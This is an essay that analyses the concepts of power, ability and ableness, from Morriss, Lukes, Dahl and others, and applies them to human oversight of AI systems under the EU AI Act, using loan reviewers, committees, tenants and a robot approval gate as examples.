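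The most prominent law on the subject, the European Union's AI Act, describes oversight mainly in terms of what people can do. Providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee them to do five things. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists the last four, and a reprint by the German firm DATUREX includes the first. The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* lists ways each ability can fail. It gives no figures on how often this happens, but the failures show how a company could provide the means of oversight without the ability to oversee.

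| What the overseer must be able to do | How the means can be there without the ability |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation | The system records anomalies in a log that the overseer doesn't see when she decides |
| Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on the system's output | The screen presents each output as a settled answer, with no sign of uncertainty |
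| Interpret the output correctly | The explanations assume knowledge that she doesn't have |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She has to refer each override to someone else |
| Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar | The system stops, but in an unsafe state |

Article 14 therefore avoids the vehicle fallacy, which a company would commit if it pointed to the stop button as proof that somebody can control the system. Under the Act, the provider builds the means of oversight into the system, and the deployer, the organization that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26(2)). A provider could do its part perfectly and still have no influence over whether the bank gives its reviewer enough time to read the files.

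None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed it along with most of the other Chapter III duties for high-risk systems, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and toys, it is 2 August 2028. A European bank with a loan reviewer would fall under the earlier date.

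Even a stop button that works may give an overseer the wrong power. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that emergency shutdowns do not amount to what he calls intervenability. He wants people to be able to change an automated system's behavior temporarily or in a single case, after which the system carries on. For decisions about individual cases, his options range from rejecting one result, to changing it or the data and thresholds behind it, to changing the rules for certain future cases. If the reviewer's only control were a switch for the whole loan system, she could stop a bad decision only by holding up every other applicant, so she might reasonably let a fairly bad one go.

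Herrmann also holds that review and intervention are inseparable. Noticing a problem is of little use to a person who can't react, and a person who can react needs to know what her intervention will do. He describes a driver whose car, while parking itself, is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. She can take over the steering, but she should also know whether the car ignores such soil by design or whether one of its cameras is dirty, because a dirty camera could cause other trouble a minute later.

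### What an overseer needs besides the button

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes two preconditions for a successful intervention. The people responsible must be capable of acting, which the paper calls oversight capability, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances.

Oversight capability has five parts. Authority means having the necessary access or permissions. Skill means knowing enough about the subject to intervene, so the loan reviewer needs to understand credit. Willingness covers how much risk the overseer will tolerate and how responsible she feels. Situation awareness means correctly understanding what is happening. Coordination matters when several people share the job. The legal right to override gives the overseer only authority, and a stop button doesn't give her even that unless she has permission to press it.

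The second precondition is that the situation allows an intervention that addresses the risk at hand. Gaube and colleagues mention how often the overseer has to intervene, the time and mental effort it takes, the money or reputation the organization would lose, how urgent the intervention is, and what harm a mistaken one might do. The organization's policies also matter. If the bank's staff would ignore a rejection, the problem seems to fall under this precondition, because the definition of authority covers only the permissions that the reviewer has received.

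Situation awareness depends on monitoring, which requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. The researchers point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting the system's outputs quickly. A reviewer who has to clear forty files an hour may have every permission she needs and still be unable to find the bad ones.

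A simple calculation shows how much the other parts matter. Suppose that the reviewer would notice half of the bad loan decisions, would reject four-fifths of those she noticed, and would find that the bank honored nine-tenths of her rejections. She would stop

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36,

or 36 percent, of the bad decisions. If the bank then installed software that carried out every rejection automatically, the last number would rise to 1, and she would stop 40 percent. Training that led her to notice nine-tenths of the bad decisions, with the old software, would bring the figure to about 65 percent. The numbers are invented, and some philosophers would leave the middle one out, because it concerns what she is willing to do and they don't count that as part of her power. But improving a vehicle that already works fairly well can plainly leave most of the problem where it was.

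Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it. They provide a template for organizations to describe their own oversight arrangements, and they tried it out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what revealed that two people were formally in charge of oversight and that each might leave it to the other, so that neither would act.

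The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar and draws on earlier research in psychology, law and computer science. The four trials tested whether people could use the template to think through their arrangements, not whether overseers who satisfy it prevent more harm than those who don't. The list is therefore a sensible guide to what can be missing, but a completed template does not measure anyone's power.

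In some ways the list is the kind of inventory that Dowding recommends, since it covers the surrounding organization as well as formal authority. But Morriss's point still applies, because an organization could satisfy every item with a reviewer who has attended a course, has a login and has signed a form accepting responsibility, all of which are only means of power.

### A score for rules and a test of a gate

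Two other works from 2026 examine the vehicle by itself, one in national rules and the other in software. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score a country's AI policies on 25 criteria, one of which is human oversight and intervention. For that one, evaluators judge how clearly the rules define mechanisms for overriding an AI system or shutting it down. Scores run from 1, when a search finds no relevant provision, to 5, when the rules specify in detail who is responsible, the procedure and, where relevant, its scope and who reviews it.

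A country could get a 5 for override mechanisms that nobody there can operate. Prabhakar and colleagues say that they measure what policies provide on paper. They caution that a carefully drafted law can score well even if enforcement is weak, and that an effective public institution can score badly because it lacks detailed published rules. A search of documents will miss a power whose vehicle is informal, such as a supervisor whom everyone obeys out of habit.

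Other criteria in the scheme cover whether the responsible institutions have staff, expertise and stable funding. These criteria bring the scheme closer to assessing what the institutions can do, but the evidence is still official documents. Human oversight also contributes only 4 percent of the total, because it is one of five equally weighted criteria in the first of five equally weighted categories. A country that went from the lowest score to the highest on this criterion would raise its overall result by 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

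Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built a software layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls, and tested it in a simulation of a robot arm on a mobile base. One part of the layer holds back certain risky actions until a human approves them. In a simulated workspace that the robot shared with people, the software blocked every request that lacked approval. When the researchers removed the part that requires approval, all of those requests went through.

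This is better evidence than a written rule, because it shows that the software does what its designers intended. In Dahl's formula, the act is withholding approval and the response is the robot staying still. The probability of that response was 1 with the gate and 0 without it. A bank that knew this much about its own software could rule out one of the two explanations for the reviewer's uselessness, that her rejections would have no effect.

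The experiment involved no humans, however. The researchers generated the approvals at random, and they say that they evaluated the gate and not the quality of human judgment, which would require a study with real users. If a person approved every request without looking, the gate would still have a perfect record, because there would be no unapproved requests to block.

Another component of the system watches the robot while it works and can refer problems to a human. It detected 61.3 percent of the violations the researchers introduced during operation, and only 24.8 percent of the cases in which a person came too close to the robot, mainly because the software ignores that signal outside the shared-workspace setting. An overseer who relied on these alerts would often not know there was anything to stop.

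Qin and colleagues nevertheless cite the 100 percent result in the Article 14 row of a table that matches parts of their system to the requirements of the AI Act. The row also lists modes in which a human takes control of the robot or forces it to stop, although the override experiment tested only the approval gate. They add that compliance depends on the quality of the policies and the organization's processes as well as on the design, and they say the table shows which component provides the technical basis for each duty. On that reading the table is accurate, since a gate that blocks unapproved actions is a good basis for human control, but whether anyone has that control depends on the person who gives the approvals.

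## Being able in general and being able on this occasion

A person can have a skill or an office and still be unable to use it on a particular occasion. *Dispositional Abilities* (Whittle 2010) reports the philosopher Bernard Berofsky's example of the tennis champion Pete Sampras, who can play tennis but can't play now because he has no racket.

Morriss uses *ability* for what a person can do across a range of normal circumstances and *ableness* for what she can do in her present circumstances. Without a racket, Sampras has the ability to play tennis but not the ableness. Lukes finds this usage rather artificial and prefers to call abilities "context-transcending" and ablenesses "context-bound". Whittle, writing about free will, calls them global and local abilities.

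Ableness and ability both describe what would happen if a person tried to do something. She has the ableness if she would succeed in her present circumstances, and the ability if she would succeed in enough different circumstances. How many are enough depends on the setting. Whittle points out that being able to run fast means one thing in a playground and another at the Olympics.

The circumstances we hold fixed can't include the person's own decision. If they did, a person who didn't try would never have the ableness to succeed, and ableness would be the same as exercise, which is the Megarians' view.

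Many other senses of ability lie between these two, because we can hold some present facts fixed and let others vary. For example, we might ask what a minister could do with this year's budget under any likely parliament. Whittle calls these intermediate abilities "fairly local". Several disagreements about power are about which facts to hold fixed.

### Having one without the other

In one of Whittle's examples, Sally can sing but freezes whenever her aunt is present. At a family party with her aunt, she has the ability to sing but lacks the ableness. In Whittle's reverse case, a jumper nearly always fails to clear a five-foot bar but clears it reliably in one fortunate set of circumstances. In those circumstances, the jumper has the ableness but still lacks the ability. A single lucky jump wouldn't show ableness, which requires that the jumper would succeed again in exactly the same circumstances.

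Similarly, a junior member of parliament can't normally defeat a government bill. But if a snowstorm keeps several government members at home and the rest of the house is evenly divided, she has the ableness to defeat one that evening. She will probably lose it by the next sitting.

Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, adds that people confuse two ways an ability can be general. A person may have the ability without an opportunity to use it, or the ability may cover a wide range of circumstances. A deputy who can sign contracts only when the director is ill still has this power when the director is well. Her power is general in Kittle's first sense, but it covers very few circumstances, so it would be a mistake to call her powerful just because she keeps it between illnesses.

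Resistance affects ability and ableness differently. Lukes observes that someone's context-bound ability is greatest when she faces the fewest obstacles, while her context-transcending ability is greater the more obstacles she could overcome. Suppose two prime ministers can both pass a budget this week. One has a large, obedient majority. The other leads a minority government and must win over opposition members one at a time, which she is good at. They have the same ableness to pass this budget, but the second has the greater ability because she can pass budgets without a majority and the first could not.

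Brian Barry made resistance part of his definition of power. According to *Power and Luck* (2012), he called a person decisive to the extent that trying makes her more likely to get what she wants. In his view, she has more power if she is decisive across a wider range of unfavorable preferences among other people. This defines power as an ability, since it counts opposition that she could overcome even if she never meets any.

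### Opening a safe without the combination

Ignorance is an unusual obstacle because it can leave a person physically able to do everything that success requires. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz imagines a woman called Maisy who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. She can turn the dial to any number, so she is physically able to make the movements that would open the safe. Intuitively, though, she can't open it.

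Schwarz presents this as an apparent difficulty for a common account of the word "can". "Hydrangeas can grow here" is true if their growing here is compatible with relevant facts such as the climate and the soil. If "Maisy can open the safe" worked the same way, it would seem true, because nothing about the safe or her fingers rules out her dialing the right numbers by chance.

One solution is to say that Maisy is able to open the safe in one sense, because some movement of her hand would open it, and unable in another, because she doesn't know which movement. If the combination consists of three numbers from 0 to 99, a single guess has a one in a million chance of being right. The difference also depends on how much time she has. At ten seconds a guess, she could try all million combinations in about 116 days of continuous dialing, so she would be certain to open the safe within four months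 if nobody interrupted her.

This distinction is independent of the one between ability and ableness. A bank clerk who usually remembers the combination but has forgotten it this morning has the ability to open the safe knowingly but lacks the ableness. Nobody has ever told Maisy the combination, so she has neither. Both of them could still make the movements that would open the safe this morning.

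Writers on power associate two tests with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, and Maisy passes only one of them. Matthew Braham and the economist Manfred Holler (2005; also a chapter of Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, 2004) follow Goldman's 1970 work in holding that someone is able to do a thing if doing it is possible. Maisy can open the safe by that test. Lukes, citing *Toward a theory of social power* (1972) among other works, lists Goldman with those who think that power involves getting what one wants. Maisy fails this second test because her wanting the safe open would not get it open.

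Braham and Holler themselves seem to assume that people know what they are doing. They describe a powerful person as someone who has an action that would bring about an outcome, and who would perform it if she wanted that outcome. Maisy has such an action and wants the outcome, but she can't pick the action out from 999,999 others. They also argue that a castaway is able to watch an opera on his laptop, and one of the conditions they list is that he knows how to operate it. And they say that a person's ability to get concessions from others depends on what she knows.

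For Morriss's practical purposes, the useful sense of "able" is usually the one that includes knowledge. Nobody would bribe an official to release a prisoner if the official didn't know which form would do it. Blame is more complicated. If Maisy leaves someone's medicine in the safe, she can excuse herself by saying that she didn't know the combination. But the excuse fails if she knew the combination was on a card in her desk, because she could have looked it up.

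### A committee of three

It is less clear whether other people's wishes belong among the circumstances we hold fixed. Lukes's example of a context-bound ability is a voter who decides the outcome only because of how everyone else's preferences happen to be arranged.

Suppose that a chair, a treasurer and a secretary decide by majority vote whether their club should buy a building. The secretary's vote matters in two of the four possible situations:

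| Chair | Treasurer | If the secretary votes yes | If the secretary votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The club buys | The club buys |
| Yes | No | The club buys | The club doesn't buy |
| No | Yes | The club buys | The club doesn't buy |
| No | No | The club doesn't buy | The club doesn't buy |

Now suppose the chair and the treasurer both want the building and will vote for it. The secretary has the ability to change the committee's decisions with her vote, but not the ableness to change this one.

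Dahl's formula gives the same result. If the act is a no vote and the response is that the purchase fails, M is 1 in the two middle rows and 0 in the other two. M is 0 in the actual situation, but its average over the four rows is 0.5. This is also the secretary's score on the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power based on how often a member's vote would be decisive.

The figure of 0.5 treats the four rows as equally likely. If the chair and the treasurer differ on only one proposal in ten, the secretary's vote will be decisive a tenth of the time. Anyone measuring her ability has to decide whether to consider only the voting rule or also how her colleagues usually vote.

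*Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), by the economists Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, gives a general method for such calculations. It defines a player's *ex post* power as how sensitive the outcome is to that player, and obtains *ex ante* power by averaging that sensitivity over preferences, actions and procedures. The secretary's *ex post* power over the purchase is 0, and her *ex ante* power is 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the weights. These two measures are close to numerical versions of ableness and ability, respectively.

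### Can a measure of power depend on preferences?

Braham and Holler think much of the work on such measures rests on a confusion. They argue that if power is a person's ability to affect an outcome, a measure of her power must not refer to her own preferences about affecting it. They call this, with deliberate exaggeration, the core theorem of the measurement of power.

Braham and Holler give three reasons for concluding that a person's power lies in the rules of the game and not in how she plays. First, being disinclined to do something is different from being unable to do it. Second, people don't ordinarily apply the concept of ability to wants and desires. Third, it would be an exercise fallacy to measure power in a way that ignored powers their owner had no wish to use. The US Congress, for example, can pass a bill over the president's veto by a two-thirds majority even if the president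 never vetoes anything.

This conclusion is broader than the theorem. The theorem excludes only the preferences of the person whose power we are measuring, and Braham and Holler say in a note that they leave the role of other players' preferences for another occasion. The secretary can't stop the purchase solely because of what the chair and the treasurer want, so we could ignore her own wishes, hold theirs fixed, and reach the same result. The theorem therefore allows both a score of 0.5 and a score of 0.

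An example that both sides discuss has the same difficulty. A federal government needs the consent of one of two provinces to pass a law, and it can make either of them a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each province prefers a tiny share of the benefits to nothing, so whichever one the government approaches first will accept. The Banzhaf index gives the government 3/4 and each province 1/4, but Napel and Widgrén consider the provinces more or less powerless. Braham and Holler reply that a province doesn't become unable to refuse just because refusing would leave it worse off. They are right about that, but if the government can go to the other province, a refusal won't stop the law, and whether the other province would accept depends on what that province wants.

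Another answer, from Braham and Holler, is that a province may hold out for more if it doesn't know whether the other has already refused, since it may suspect that the government has nowhere else to go. In that case the provinces have some bargaining power after all.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that other people's preferences help determine the outcomes a person can choose between, which they call her set of outcome alternatives. The secretary can choose between buying and not buying if her colleagues are split, but if they both want the building, buying is the only outcome she can get. Napel and Widgrén also point out that the Banzhaf index is formally the same as a measure engineers use for a component's importance in a system. Committee members, unlike components, often try to guess what the others will do.

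Napel and Widgrén also claim, more surprisingly, that a person's preferences can affect her power through what others expect of her. Suppose the treasurer secretly dislikes the building but hates being the only one to vote against anything. If he expects the secretary to support the purchase, he will vote yes, and her vote will make no difference. If he expects her to oppose it, he will vote no, and her vote will be decisive. So what she wants can change what she can do, and saying this does not confuse unwillingness with inability. Their political example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What his oil money could buy depended partly on what other governments thought he wanted to do with imported engineering parts and chemicals.

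Braham and Holler could answer that the treasurer is responding to what he believes the secretary wants, since he would still vote yes if she had hidden her opposition. A measure of her ableness would therefore have to include her reputation, but perhaps not her preferences. This seems a fair answer, although her reputation and her preferences will rarely differ on a committee of three people who know one another well.

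Napel and Widgrén also distinguish saying that someone has a power from measuring how much of it she has, just as all table salt is soluble but some varieties are more soluble than others. To measure power across many situations, they would give more weight to the more likely ones and none to those that can't arise when everyone acts rationally. Giving those situations no weight is the contentious part. It makes sense for predicting next year's decisions, but if presidents always foresaw when Congress would override a veto and never vetoed those bills, the measure could count the power to override as zero. Napel and Widgrén do say that a measure which counts only rational play is not the best choice in every context.

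They also see no clear line between physical constraints and constraints that come from preferences. They quote Hume's comparison of the armed enemy to a man in chains, and add that even a man in chains might escape. Even if this is wrong about the enemy's own power, it seems right about the power of other people. For someone who wants to get into a building, a guard who refuses to open the door has much the same effect as a lock.

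Dowding accepts something from each side. In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, he treats a person's power as depending partly on the rules and partly on luck, his term for how preferences happen to be distributed. Luck matters because the distribution of preferences determines which coalitions are likely to form.

Braham and Holler responded in *Power and Preferences Again* (2005), and Schmidtchen and Steunenberg defended an index that combines the actors' preferences with the decision rules in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (2011). Napel and Widgrén themselves have doubts about that index because it scores players by how close outcomes come to what they want, so a member who happened to like everything the others decided would score very high.

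Which measure to use should depend on what someone wants to know. Braham remarks that people who design voting rules usually care about how the rules distribute votes, whatever issues come up later. They don't know who will sit on the committee or what those members will want, so they should let the preferences vary. A lobbyist who wants to stop the club from buying the building tonight should hold the preferences fixed. Spending money on the secretary won't help him unless she is good at changing the treasurer's mind.

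### What a group can do together

If all three members vote to buy the building, none of them is decisive, because two votes would have been enough. But their votes together still settle the matter, so it would be odd to conclude that none of them had anything to do with the purchase. Abizadeh (2025) argues that an agent can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it, which suggests that decisiveness is too narrow a test of power.

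Lukes allows that groups can also have power if they can act together, which requires that they either have no coordination problems or can overcome them. Dowding warns that a group may fail to act together because no member has a reason to begin.

Suppose a hundred tenants rent from the same landlord. If at least sixty of them withhold their rent, he will have to cut each tenant's rent by $600 a year. Joining the strike costs a tenant $100 in legal fees, and if fewer than sixty join, the landlord will evict those who did. A strike by sixty tenants would cost the strikers $6,000 in total and save the hundred tenants $60,000 in the first year.

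A single tenant, however, will lose her home if she joins and fewer than 59 others strike. If 60 or more others strike, she will get the rent cut anyway and can save $100 by staying out. She gains from joining only if exactly 59 others strike, in which case she gains $500. So no tenant has a reason to strike first, even though they would all be better off after a successful strike.

The tenants lack the ableness to get the rent cut tonight, since they have no organization and no reason to expect one another to join, but they may still have the ability. People who live in the same building can usually hold a meeting and collect signatures, and the tenants could sign a pledge that binds nobody until sixty have signed. A tenant who signs first then risks nothing, because her signature has no effect if too few others follow. She may still be tempted to let sixty others pay the fees, but $100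 is a much smaller obstacle than eviction. If such a pledge would succeed in most ordinary circumstances, the tenants have the ability to get the cut and lack the ableness only until they have organized the pledge.

The tenants can be unable to strike even though nothing stops them except their own choices. If they were one person, it would be reasonable to call this unwillingness instead. But a group with no procedure for making decisions hasn't decided against anything. Every tenant may want the strike and be ready to join if enough others would, and for each of them the behavior of the other ninety-nine is part of her circumstances.

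Whittle makes a related point that when we ask whether she and a man called Tom can lift a piano, we are asking about the two of them together. Two people in a room can agree to lift, so what they could do if they cooperated is a good guide to what they can do. It is a much worse guide for a hundred tenants, and worse still for thousands of strangers who have no way of reaching one another. Such strangers lack even the ability, because although they could make a combination of movements that would work, as Maisy's hand could at the dial, nobody is in a position to select it.

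The same caution applies to groups that look powerful. The owners of a country's largest companies could perhaps bring down a government if they all stopped investing at once. But an owner who stopped alone might only lose business to her competitors. The damage the owners could do together therefore doesn't show that they rule the country, unless they have some way of acting together, such as an association that can punish members who go on investing.

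## People who could act but never would

A hundred tenants may fail to strike because none of them can count on the others, but sometimes only a person's own will keeps her from acting. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) imagines a man called Joe who cares so little about his neighbor that he is certain never to help him. Estlund concludes that Joe can help but won't, since he would probably succeed if he tried.

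Someone who needed Joe's help might find it strange to insist that he could give it, because if he will never use his power, they are no better off than if he had none.

### What would happen if she tried

Estlund is relying on a version of the conditional analysis of ability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives in this form:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

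The philosopher G. E. Moore defended something like this in 1912, and David Hume came close to it much earlier. In 1739, in the *Treatise*, Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous. Nine years later, he described liberty as a power to act or not to act as the will decides, and he thought everyone who was "not a prisoner and in chains" had it. A person could have such a power all her life and never use it.

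The analysis leaves out how likely a person is to act, as does the first probability in Dahl's formula. Joe therefore has the same ability to help as a kind neighbor who is equally strong.

One of the two standard counterexamples to the analysis is a masked ability, which a person has but something interferes with when she tries to use it. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) gives the example of someone who can do a handstand but would fall over if she tried it drunk or on a shaky boat. Being drunk doesn't take away her ability. Similarly, a good golfer may miss an easy putt that he is able to make.

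A defender can reply that the analysis is about ableness, what a person can do in her present circumstances, and that the golfer lacked the ableness to sink that putt. Vetter and Jaster point out that, by this reasoning, if you try to pick up a coin and it slips, you were unable to pick it up just then, and the same is true of anyone who fails at anything. It seems better to loosen the analysis. Estlund says that a person can do something if she would *tend* to succeed were she to try and not give up. This allows for the golfer's occasional miss without counting a lucky result, such as drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, as an ability, because people who try to draw that card don't tend to succeed.

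The other counterexample concerns people who can't even try. In 1968 Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to small red candies, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, so by the conditional analysis he is able to. But he can't choose to, and Lehrer says he is "utterly unable to touch one". A woman in a coma is a plainer case. If she tried to raise her arm, she would raise it, but only because she would no longer be in a coma.

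### Whether someone who can't try is able to act

Susan Wolf gives the example of a person attacked on a dark street who is too frightened even to consider screaming. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin thinks this victim can scream, because she knows how and doesn't have laryngitis. In Vihvelin's view, the victim can't bring herself to scream, and people confuse this with being unable to scream.

Southwood and Gilabert (2016), in *Ability and Volitional Incapacity*, argue that this reply doesn't save the conditional analysis, whichever way we understand "bring herself to". If it means acting on a choice she has reached by deliberating, then Vihvelin is right that people can do things they can't bring themselves to do, because the victim might still scream spontaneously. But the conditional analysis would then have to depend on what people would do if they deliberated first, and this gives wrong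 answers in other cases. Someone who can catch a ball thrown to her as she comes through the door would probably miss it if she stopped to deliberate.

Suppose instead that it just means choosing, in a sense in which every action requires a choice. Then a victim who can't choose to scream has no way to scream, and it is hard to see how she could still be able to.

Michael Fara tries to rescue the idea by treating abilities as dispositions. He argues that nothing has a disposition to respond to conditions that can't arise for it. A rubber ball nailed to a wall isn't disposed to bounce when dropped, and a woman in a coma isn't disposed to raise her arm when she tries. Randolph Clarke objects that, on this view, salt would stop being soluble once sealed in an unbreakable container. Vetter and Jaster find the objection convincing, and conclude that abilities and dispositions differ in this respect.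 Salt needs only the right structure to be soluble, but to have an ability, at least in one important sense, a person must also be able to start the action. Comparing an unused power to an unbroken glass therefore works well when a person doesn't try to use the power, but badly when the person is unable to try.

### Choosing not to act

Kenny's two-way powers, which people can use or not as they choose, help to separate these groups. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, follows Kenny in holding that something is in a person's power when she has the ability and the opportunity to do it. A two-way power also requires the ability and the opportunity not to do it. A cook with eggs, a pan and free hands can make an omelette or choose not to.

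Alvarez warns against thinking of this as two separate powers, one to cook and one to refrain. A one-way power, such as hearing, necessarily operates when the conditions are right. If the cook had two one-way powers, she would both make the omelette and not make it.

Choosing not to act can also be a use of a two-way power. Someone who decides not to greet a colleague has done something to him, and an ambassador who stays silent when provoked may prevent a diplomatic incident. A reviewer who reads ten thousand loan files and decides each time not to reject the result could be using her control over the loans ten thousand times, though she never uses her power to reject one. If she merely forgot about the files, it is less clear that she was using any power, and Alvarez leaves such cases open.

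It would be circular to argue that the reviewer has control because she refrained from rejecting a loan. Vetter notes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that a person can refrain only from what she was able to do, so to know that the reviewer refrained, we would already have to know that she could have rejected the loan.

John Stuart Mill refrained on principle from using the extensive power that nineteenth-century English law gave husbands over their wives. In *The Subjection of Women*, he traced that power back to a time when a husband had the power of life and death over his wife and was her "sole tribunal and law". When he married Harriet Taylor in 1851, he wrote a statement protesting against the powers he was about to acquire and promising never to use them. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, argues that Mill still had this power, since he could have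 got his way with his wife if he had wanted to. Mill was powerless to give it up without a change in the law, but that doesn't mean he lacked power over his wife.

### Three views of unwillingness

The strict view, as we can call it, is that unwillingness never reduces a person's power. Estlund comes close to holding it. He argues against the claim that a demanding theory of justice must be false if people are too selfish to live by it. He accepts that nobody has to do what they can't do, but denies that selfishness makes people unable to do what justice requires. He imagines a man called Bill who dumps his garbage by the road and pleads that he can't bring himself to stop. Bill isn't ill, and he wishes he had more willpower, but dumping the garbage is easier than wrapping it up and taking it to the curb. Estlund thinks it would be silly to accept this as an excuse, and that it would be no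 better an excuse if everybody else were just as selfish.

Wiens (2015) argued against Estlund, who replied that when people cannot bring themselves to do something, it does not follow that they are unable to do it. That seems right about Joe and Bill. But if the rule has no exceptions, it gives the wrong answer about the woman in a coma, and probably about the man with the candies. Estlund avoids these cases by setting aside addictions, phobias and compulsions, which he calls clinical.

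The strict view is plausible only for what a person is unwilling to do now, because unwillingness at one time can reduce ability later. Napel and Widgrén describe two equally skillful hockey players, one of whom is often tired on Saturdays because he goes to a bar with friends the night before. His preference for going out on Friday leaves him less able to score on Saturday.

The choice view makes an exception for people who can't choose otherwise. Braham and Holler accept a similar exception, though they otherwise ignore a person's preferences when measuring her power. Napel and Widgrén report that Braham and Holler would not count an option as hers if a phobia made her unable to want it. Someone who always takes the stairs because of claustrophobia would therefore lack the option of arriving by elevator, while someone who always takes them for exercise would have it. Napel and Widgrén object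 that strong aversions shade into phobias, so there is no good place to draw the line.

One way to distinguish people who could act but never would from people who can't is to ask whether they can act on what they consider a good reason. Vihvelin says that Wolf's victim can't. Mill could, but he saw no good reason to use his power over his wife. This is the right result, because it would be odd if a husband lost his legal power by being decent enough not to use it. But the test seems to excuse Bill, who thinks he should stop dumping his garbage and still doesn't.

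Incentives may be a better guide to whether someone is able to choose. Estlund observes that threats and rewards often change what people can bring themselves to do. A modest fine would probably be enough for Bill, while no fine could wake someone from a coma. Phobias lie in between, because some people with a fear of spiders would touch one for a large enough sum. This makes being able to choose a matter of degree, as Napel and Widgrén say it is, but many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. Being firmly disposed not to choose something should not count as being unable to choose it. Southwood and Gilabert mention such a disposition as one possible meaning of being incapable of a choice, but that meaning would make Joe incapable of helping, and perhaps make Mill incapable of using his legal rights.

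On the forecast view, a person's unwillingness to act counts in assessing her power whenever the purpose is to predict what will happen. Hume held a similar view in the *Treatise*, and Napel and Widgrén apply a version of it when they weight a person's possible choices by how likely she is to make them. They prefer this to treating each option as either fully available or unavailable.

The forecast view is right that predictions have to take account of what people want, and for anyone whose safety depends on Joe, the forecast is what matters. But the view is unsatisfactory as an account of power, as Mill's marriage shows. Someone could have correctly predicted that Mill would not use his rights against his wife, and could have predicted the same of a husband in a country that gave him no such rights. Yet if both men had changed their minds, only Mill would have had the law on his side.

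The view can mislead even people who ask about power only for practical purposes. Someone choosing an official to bribe needs to know what each official could do if a bribe made her willing, and a forecast that she won't help leaves this out. To predict what would happen if someone's wants changed, we have to know what she can do regardless of what she wants now.

The choice view therefore seems the best of the three as an account of who has power. A forecast is better treated as a separate figure that combines a person's power with how likely she is to use it.

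### Four reviewers who never override

Suppose a bank has four reviewers who check its AI loan system's decisions, and none of them has ever rejected one. If each would notice half of the bad decisions and have nine-tenths of her rejections honored, as in the earlier calculation, any of them could stop 45 percent of the bad decisions by trying. They differ only in why they have never rejected anything. One reads every file and agrees with every decision. Another notices bad decisions but expects her manager to punish her if she rejects them. A third approves each file out of habit as soon as it opens, and the fourth doesn't care what happens to the applicants.

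| Why she never overrides | Strict view | Choice view | Forecast view |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees with every decision | Has the power | Has the power | Would stop 45 percent of bad decisions if they began to arrive |
| She fears punishment | Has the power | Has the power, unless fear leaves her unable to choose | Will stop none while the threat lasts |
| She defers from habit | Has the power | Has the power if an ordinary reminder would make her think about a file | Will stop none while the habit lasts |
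| She doesn't care | Has the power | Has the power | Will stop none while she remains indifferent |

The reviewer who agrees with the system has power on every view, but on the forecast view this depends on what we forecast. If the system keeps making good decisions, the number she will reject next month is zero, so we have to forecast what she would do about a bad one. But she might agree because she makes the same mistakes as the system, for example if both underrate self-employed people. She would then let those mistakes through however hard she tried. This would be a lack of knowledge, like Maisy's with the safe, and it could count against her power on all three views.

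Fear is more complicated than the table suggests. Most people who are afraid of losing a bonus can still choose to risk it, so the frightened reviewer is usually more like Bill than like Wolf's victim. She might send a rejection, then withdraw it when her manager calls. On the simple conditional analysis, this would count against her ability, because she tried and failed. On Estlund's version, she is able to stop the loan, because she would tend to succeed if she didn't give up.

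But even on the strict view, she can't stop the loan and keep her bonus. The manager has taken that option away from her, however brave she is. A supporter of the strict view can therefore say that threats reduce people's power without saying that fear does. No one has taken a similar option away from the indifferent reviewer.

Whether the habitual reviewer could act depends largely on what we imagine her trying to do. She could obviously press a button marked "reject", which takes a moment. Finding a bad loan decision takes longer, and she would have to follow up an odd figure or notice a missing document. In *Adaptive abilities*, Mayr and Vetter (2023) criticize the conditional analysis and its successors for capturing only a person's control over *whether* she does something. They argue that people also need control over *how* they do it, as when a speaker shortens a talk because time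 is running out. By that standard, the bank would learn little from knowing that its reviewer could press the button. It would also need to know whether she could still work through a difficult file, and whether a reminder would be enough to make her start.

The indifferent reviewer is in the same position as Joe, the swimmer who let a child drown. On both the strict view and the choice view, she has the power to stop bad loans, so she can't claim that she was unable to help. On the forecast view she could claim this, and the less she cared, the better her excuse would be. But an applicant would be no better off with her than with a reviewer whose rejections the bank ignored.

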